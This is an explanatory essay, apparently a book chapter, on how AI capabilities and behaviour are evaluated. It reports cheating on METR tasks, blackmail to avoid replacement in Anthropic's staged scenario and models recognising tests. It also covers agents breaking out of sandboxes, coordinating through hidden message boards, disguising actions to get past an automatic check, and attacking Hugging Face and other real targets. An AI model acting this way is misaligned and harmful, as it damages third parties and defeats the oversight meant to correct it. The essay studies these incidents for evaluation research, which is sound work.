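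Even a good forecast from pretraining doesn't account for the effects of later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which later training often drew out abilities the model already had, so models with similar amounts of compute performed very differently. Developers still have to test the finished model, and the result depends heavily on how they test it.

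### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The AI gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, so the test is somewhat like tailcalled's Factorio proposal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the test's maker, ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

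With the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
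|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 17.5% alone would have given a very poor idea of what Astra could do. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first, and the runs with the second harness were also cheaper.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness score to compare companies' models fairly, and the other score to show how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness.

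Sol's low scores had puzzled OpenAI because it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the claim that the harness matters a great deal.

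The rules for counting successes can matter just as much. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently it finishes each one.

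In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
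| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, so the usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably underestimates its honest ability, and counting cheating as success probably overestimates it. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

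METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The people responsible for a first test may have neither, and they will have no trend to use if their system is the first of its kind.

### What a low score can mean

A system that fails a test may still be able to do the task, whereas a genuine success shows that it can. The harness may have been poor, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out. The system may also have held back on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed models underperforming in evaluations.

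Suppose testers initially think a system is equally likely to have or lack some ability. A system with the ability passes the test 60% of the time, and one without it passes 2% of the time, through luck or a flaw in the test. A pass then raises the probability that the ability is present from 50% to about 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 29%. In the example about friendliness, by contrast, a failure was usually more informative than a pass.

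Trying a different harness helps if it has an independent chance of bringing out the ability. If the system also failed with the second harness, the probability that it has the ability would fall to about 14%. Repeating the test with the first harness would help much less if that harness caused the failure.

Testers could also miss an ability in a large model if they drop a technique because it didn't help small ones. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out intermediate steps improved their results only when the models had around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer but helped much larger ones.

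Apparent successes can mislead too. OpenAI found that parts of one test collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and excluded that collection from its results. Models can also use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Testers can often settle such doubts by checking how the system reached its answer or by giving it new problems, but they can never try every possible harness.

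A claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability needs a description of how the testers looked for it. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, the claim can be no stronger than the evidence that the testers looked properly. If the test misses an ability, the system may get safeguards meant for a less capable system.

### Testing at intervals during training

Developers who test successive checkpoints have to keep the gap between tests short enough that the model does not become dangerous before anyone notices. Suppose its time horizon doubles every d days, and the developers want a stronger box in place before it reaches m times the last measured value. If a test takes r days to run and interpret, the next one has to begin within

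d × log₂(m) − r days.

For example, suppose the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, the developers have set the limit at 45 hours, and a test takes ten days. If the horizon doubles every 30 days, they have about 50 days before they must start the next test. If it doubles every 15 days, they have only about 20. The time shrinks by more than half because the test still takes ten days.

Measurement uncertainty matters even more. METR's 95% interval for Sol under its usual rule extended to 40 hours. At the slower rate of growth, a model whose true value was 40 hours would reach the limit in about five days, before the next test could be completed. Cautious developers should use the upper end of the estimate to calculate the time between tests, and may have to pause training until the results are in.

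These figures assume steady growth. If an ability improves sharply once the loss falls below a certain level, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found for two exams, testing on a fixed timetable could easily miss the change. Developers could test more often as the loss approaches the level at which earlier models gained the ability, but this gives no warning of abilities that no earlier model had. They should test again after any major change to the harness, because such a change can make the system more capable even if its weights stay the same.

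Full tests of every checkpoint take time, so some researchers are looking for quicker estimates, as in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026). Developers can also reduce the work by deciding in advance how far a result applies. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, METR judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from models copying themselves and operating outside anyone's control. METR still had to examine GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before applying that judgement to it. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, found no changes critical to those risks in the model's design, training incentives or available tools, and concluded that the earlier judgement still applied.

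### How well tests predict use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, and calls this the "evaluation gap". One reason is that many tests do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Even those that do may not predict how a system performs in ordinary use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored nearly the same on standard tests as more reliable models. People also use these systems in so many ways that testers cannot anticipate every failure.

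Tests can overstate or understate a system's abilities. The report says that test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because real tasks are messier than test questions. It also warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, since models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore overestimate how useful a system will be while underestimating the harm it can do.

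## Experiments on how models behave in staged settings

To learn what a system tends to do, experimenters usually stage a situation in which it could gain something by behaving badly, and count how often it does so. Nobody gets hurt, and the experimenters can repeat the situation hundreds of times with small changes. But the count predicts behaviour elsewhere only if the system responds to the staged situation as it would to a real one.

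### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

Some early experiments used worlds about as simple as a board game. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) put reinforcement learning agents on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. An agent moves one cell at a time and normally loses a point for each step. In several of the worlds, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal. The agent learns from these rewards, while a second score, hidden from it, records how well it did what the designers wanted.

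In one world, a supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The shortest path to the goal crosses a yellow tile. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present, and none otherwise. The hidden score deducts the 30 points in both cases, because the designers want the agent to take the longer path whether or not anyone is watching.

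*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the unsupervised shortcut a reward of 47 and a hidden score of 17. That is 50 points for the goal, minus three for the steps, minus the 30 that only the hidden score counts. Suppose the long path takes ten steps and so earns 40 points on both scores. The averages are then:

| What the agent does | Reward | Hidden score | Reward when supervised |
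|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long path | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 43.5 | 28.5 | 40 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 | 17 |

The second kind of agent earns the most reward, so reward learning should produce it. A tester who watches only when the supervisor is present will see a score of 40 points and be unable to tell this agent from the first kind.

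Leike and colleagues trained two agents, called A2C and Rainbow after their learning algorithms, for a million steps per run. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Both agents learned to respond to a sign in the grid that changed the penalty for stepping on a tile, which is not deception in the usual sense. Leike and colleagues expected this failure because neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding it. They accept that judging an agent by a score it cannot see may seem unfair, but reply that real reward signals often leave out part of what people want. The experiment shows that a system can learn to behave differently under supervision without understanding what supervision is. But these agents could see directly whether they had a supervisor, whereas a system in a boxed test would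 have to work that out.

In another of the worlds, a small change between training and use was enough to make the agents fail. They learned to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over lava, and the experimenters then moved the bridge by one cell. Average scores fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

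Leike and colleagues offered the grids as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one, but they say passing the checks cannot prove that a problem is absent.

### Language models in the same worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. Their prompts left out the aim, the rewards and the dangers, because the models' training data might have included descriptions of these grids, and the models could then have imitated the safe answer.

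In the absent-supervisor world, the models' average rewards ranged from 14.8 to 28.1, and their hidden scores from 0.4 to 13.4. Each model's reward exceeded its hidden score by 13.5 to 17.1 points. That is close to the 15-point gap in the table for an agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised. An agent that always takes the shortcut has the same gap, so the gap alone cannot show whether a model behaves differently when supervised. These models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. Since nobody had told them what the marks on the grid meant, this is better evidence of how they understood the world than of any wish to avoid being caught.

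Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward alone. Before training, these models scored near the bottom and showed no such gap. After training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that always took the shortcut could average a reward of only about 32, so the larger model had probably learned to take the long path when supervised. If so, the more capable model had become an agent that would pass a supervised test. The evidence is thin because the larger model's training had not yet settled when they reported the result.

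In this world, one tile may switch the agent off, and the designers want the agent neither to seek nor to avoid this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average hidden score of 41.27, about the highest possible. But the logs showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. When the tile switched it off, the model concluded that it had picked up the object. A tester who saw only the score would have thought that the model accepted being switched off.

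A model may also fail because it doesn't know what it is supposed to do. To check this, Çağatan and Zhao used a boat race in which the agent can collect points by moving back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. They told one model to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. Another model reached 48 without being told, so not knowing the aim explains only part of the failure.

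### Blackmail in an invented company

Experimenters can present a language model with a temptation by describing it in ordinary prose. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

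The experiment shows that the models could choose blackmail without anyone asking for it. These rates do not predict how often they would do so in a real office, because Anthropic deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and put the useful secret directly in front of it. The rate in practice would depend on how often models meet a situation like this one, which the experiment does not measure.

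Anthropic also had Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said that it was a test. Let r be the share of runs in which it says the scenario is real. The overall rate of blackmail is then

0.551r + 0.065(1 − r).

The rate is about 31% if r is one half and about 11% if r is one tenth, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases once it has decided whether the scenario is real. A later model could look much safer simply because it recognises more tests.

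The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% does not prove that the model's belief changed its behaviour, because Anthropic did not assign the beliefs at random. A model already inclined to refuse might also have been more inclined to notice how contrived the scenario was, or to call it a test to explain its refusal.

### AISI's simulated runs of Astra

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-6 Astra with a different temptation: internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. The model was given a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other language models wrote all the responses Astra received from its tools, so it could not reach a real network. This made the runs safer than those with open internet access described in AISI's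 *Incident Report*.

AISI ran the experiment before Astra's public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are separate programs that check a model's activity, and OpenAI uses them to block this kind of attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a serious, unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Because the models were tested without one of their main safeguards, the figures help show what the models themselves tend to do but do not measure the risk from the finished product.

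Clearer instructions reduced the rate of the behaviour about thirtyfold. OpenAI's system card reports it in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. With only two cases, the true rate under the clearer instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The 12% and the 29.2% presumably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so averaging them would be misleading.

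Most of the attacks seem to have depended on an ambiguous instruction. This is only partly reassuring, because people often give ambiguous instructions, and a model that always chooses the most permissive reading will sometimes do serious damage.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two earlier models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the experiment may exaggerate what Astra would do under human supervision. The results apply better to agents left unattended.

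OpenAI ran a similar test and found the opposite difference between the models. It gave them extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after its models broke into Hugging Face. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, but says it did not build training environments to match the test.

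OpenAI cautions that its test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. Taken alone, its results would suggest that Astra was much less likely than Sol to overstep its limits, but AISI's would suggest the reverse. Neither experiment measured a general willingness to stay within limits, and a model probably has no single trait of that kind.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were not real, its attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. Opus 4 behaved better when it said that the scenario was a test, but thinking so might have made an attack seem harmless to Astra.

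A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies incorrectly said that parts of their environment were simulated before they took actions outside their limits. Such mistakes make a model dangerous even if it attacks only what it believes to be fake.

### How often models recognise a test

Passing a test is weaker evidence of friendliness if the model can tell it is being tested, so researchers have tried to measure this evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues (2025), asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. A score of 0.83 means that if one test transcript and one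 real transcript are picked at random, the model rates the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) builds on this method, but it collects new test transcripts for each model it examines, whereas Needham and colleagues used a fixed collection, with many transcripts from other models. This matters because a model might give itself away, or notice something odd, in ways that do not appear in another model's transcript.

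The collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Most of the test transcripts are chats, while a larger share of the real ones are coding sessions. Someone who labelled every chat a test and every coding session real would be right about 62% of the time, using nothing but the type of transcript. Researchers therefore need to compare test and real transcripts of the same type before concluding that a model recognises tests.

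In both studies, the researchers ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. A model may answer correctly and still never consider the question while it works. Other researchers check whether a model mentions that it might be in a test in the reasoning it writes before it acts. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run.

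Rates were much higher in Apollo's tests of Astra, which included six environments meant to reveal deception or sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning effort, the reasoning in 41.1% of Astra's samples from these environments included a statement that the model was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

In one of these environments, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data could cause harm, and Astra falsified none. At its earlier rate it would have done so about 34 times, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. Yet Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because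 the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

Researchers who count a model's written remarks about being tested can miss some of its awareness. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, and a model that writes less has fewer opportunities to mention a test. The count can also overstate the importance of awareness, since a model may write that a task looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. OpenAI therefore looks separately for cases in which thoughts about oversight seem to lead to the behaviour. Another language model judges this from the written reasoning, so the result is an interpretation and does not establish a cause.

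Hiding the signs of a test is hard. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators, despite the countermeasures in place at the start.

### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the recognition while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a 2025 study of covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles against such behaviour, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so the improvement might have been partly a response to the tests. Covert behaviour fell further when the researchers increased the model's awareness of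 being tested, and rose when they reduced it.

This is better evidence than the Opus 4 comparison because the researchers themselves changed the model's awareness of being tested. It suggests that some of the improvement, though not necessarily much, would disappear outside tests.

Anthropic tried to suppress the idea of a test inside the model itself when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. While a language model reads, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can collect these lists for texts that resemble tests and for texts that resemble real use, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, d, is a rough internal direction for "this is a test". During a run, they replace the internal state h with

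h − αd,

where α controls how strongly they suppress the idea. The model still receives the same scenario, but the part of its internal state that marks the scenario as artificial is weaker. In some of Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often after such changes, so its good behaviour in the ordinary tests had depended partly on recognising them.

The method has the advantage of not relying on what the model says about itself. But the direction may represent more than the idea of a test. Test scenarios often contain suspicious requests and unlikely coincidences, so suppressing the direction may also make the model less wary of anything suspicious. Changing the internal state can also make a model perform worse. To allow for this, researchers can repeat the run with a random direction of the same size. If the model misbehaves as much with the random direction, losing awareness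 of the test was probably not the cause.

### Scenes taken from real work

Experimenters can also start from real tasks. To test Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra and Sol each write a new last turn. Another language model imitated the tools' responses.

A monitoring program graded the results by severity and gave Astra 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but OpenAI treats it mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers set different kinds of tasks.

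The simulation was fairly realistic. OpenAI showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original transcripts. The originals came from several models, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase the simulation caused.

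When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the difference, though the models may have recognized other tests without saying so.

Realistic tasks also have disadvantages. Tens of thousands of them produced only a few dozen cases of serious misbehaviour, and because the models wrote only the last turn, they had little chance to develop a harmful plan over a long project. Staged temptations like Anthropic's produce many more cases, but the models recognise them more easily as tests. A group with a new system could use both, and would have reason to worry if the system behaved well in the obvious tests but badly in the realistic ones.

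### Adding other agents

tailcalled's 2015 proposal included adding copies of the AI to the simulated world to see whether they cooperated. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), comes close to this. Copies of the same language model played a game in which one player could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice as much. Everyone gains if all the players give, but each does better in the short run by keeping its own resources. The agents knew something of how their partners had behaved before, and the strategies of the most successful players were passed on to the next generation.

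In a game that rewards cooperation, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results varied between runs with the same model, so a single run could mislead a developer about how well its copies cooperate. All of these models are now old. Cooperation in the game is plainly good for everyone involved, but a developer also has to worry about copies that cooperate against their supervisors.

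OpenAI's tests of Astra address that worry more directly. In one, an agent has a web browsing task but no internet access. It can reach a simulated message board that already contains messages encouraging it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Both Astra and Sol found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

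OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the rates for Sol are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use. The test also involved only one live agent: the experimenters wrote the messages beforehand, and no other agent replied, bargained or shared what it had learned. Astra's result is good evidence that it would ignore improper instructions of this kind, but weaker evidence about what a group of Astra agents would do if they could talk to one another.

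Agents may also look for one another without any prompting. In the models' reasoning from its test with the planted target, OpenAI found that Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. That rate is low for one agent, but a developer may run thousands at once. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.2% chance of trying, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one did. Experimenters would have to run many agents together to study whether the others would answer.

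## Real tests that crossed their boundary, and one that did not

Staged tests do not show whether a model would treat real targets as it treats invented ones. In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that models under test had acted on real computers and people. OpenAI and Anthropic had believed their tests were cut off from the internet, while AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Nobody planned these episodes as experiments on behaviour, so they lack the controls of a staged test. Most of the information about them comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong.

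### OpenAI's long-running model

In the mildest case, OpenAI withdrew staff access to the long-running model that disproved a geometry conjecture, after failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI relied on a sandbox and checks of individual actions to keep the model within its limits.

OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up and returned to the user when a restriction stopped them. This made the sandbox look stronger than it was. The new model often kept looking for a way past. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules ask for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting its entry.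 OpenAI soon closed the entry but could not undo the leak, which was harmless and perhaps even useful. Other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

In another run, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to obtain them. An automatic check blocked the attempt, so the model disguised its next attempt. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that the disguise was meant to get past the check. Anyone reading along would have caught it at once, but the check evaluated one action at a time.

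OpenAI has since added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. The company also found that its models retain instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions improved their behavior. Some of the disobedience may therefore have resulted from poor retention, which a short test would be unlikely to reveal.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one of the misses, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop and had no effect only because it timed out.

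### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it traced a much more serious incident to its own tests. It had been testing several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

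OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own sandbox, with no internet access or contact with the others. But the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal service, and they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet through it. They then used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

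People at OpenAI had seen parts of this well before the attack. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team observed the messages and the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

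Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until four days later, after a separate alert about unusual activity. Poor communication inside OpenAI was part of the failure, because some staff had known since May that the limits did not hold, while others kept running tests that depended on them.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

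Most of these agents seem to have been stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. So they looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues in other runs of the test stored at Hugging Face.

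Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, but agrees that many continued for days after they had the answer because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong, as OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

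The agents often knew that they had gone beyond their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and carried on towards its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. At least one refused, and the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes the reasoning in which it recognised the activity as malicious.

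OpenAI traces some of this to training. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment to cheat, and the training rewarded some of these attempts. Agents also communicated secretly more often, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier training incidents, so this part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

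### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. These were also hacking exercises, in which the model had to find secret information on a network. The prompt told Claude that everything was simulated and it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The models had their usual safety training, but not the classifiers and monitoring that accompany the public versions.

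In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing such a package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers' date was in 2026. Its training text presumably ended before then, so the correct date looked fake to it.

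An internal research model behaved better, but only after it had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one. It later noticed that the computer had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its own records for up to three months.

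The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing adds to this account, describing four models and sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In one session, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and reached an individual's personal data. Hindustan Times says Anthropic had not disclosed the incidents before, but three of the four models are presumably those in the July post. Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report on the filing, adds that each model worked alone and that Anthropic found no sign of concealment or deliberate evasion of oversight.

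### AISI's runs on the live internet

The closest thing to a deliberate unboxed test took place in Britain. AISI was comparing two simulated networks for hacking exercises, and ran seven models on them 122 times. To see what the models could do in the position of a capable human attacker, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. A sandbox still separated the agents from AISI's other systems. It held, and none of the agents tried to break out.

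In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Most were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

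The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

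Because every run had internet access, these counts are more informative about the models than Anthropic's are. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) involved unsanctioned action, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. If the runs were independent, the rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore reflect a single agent's initiative. By the 3/n rule, the other five models could still have a shared rate of up to about 7%.

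AISI cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's cases, where the prompt had given the models a reason to believe something false.

### Cohere's test of a Qwen model

In October, the boundary held in a security test that the Canadian AI company Cohere ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download and run. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, it then examined the computer it was on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet connection.

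Cohere put the rate of such attempts at fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests. A single user would rarely encounter one, but a service handling ten million actions a week could have up to 100. With normal network access, the request could have reached the server.

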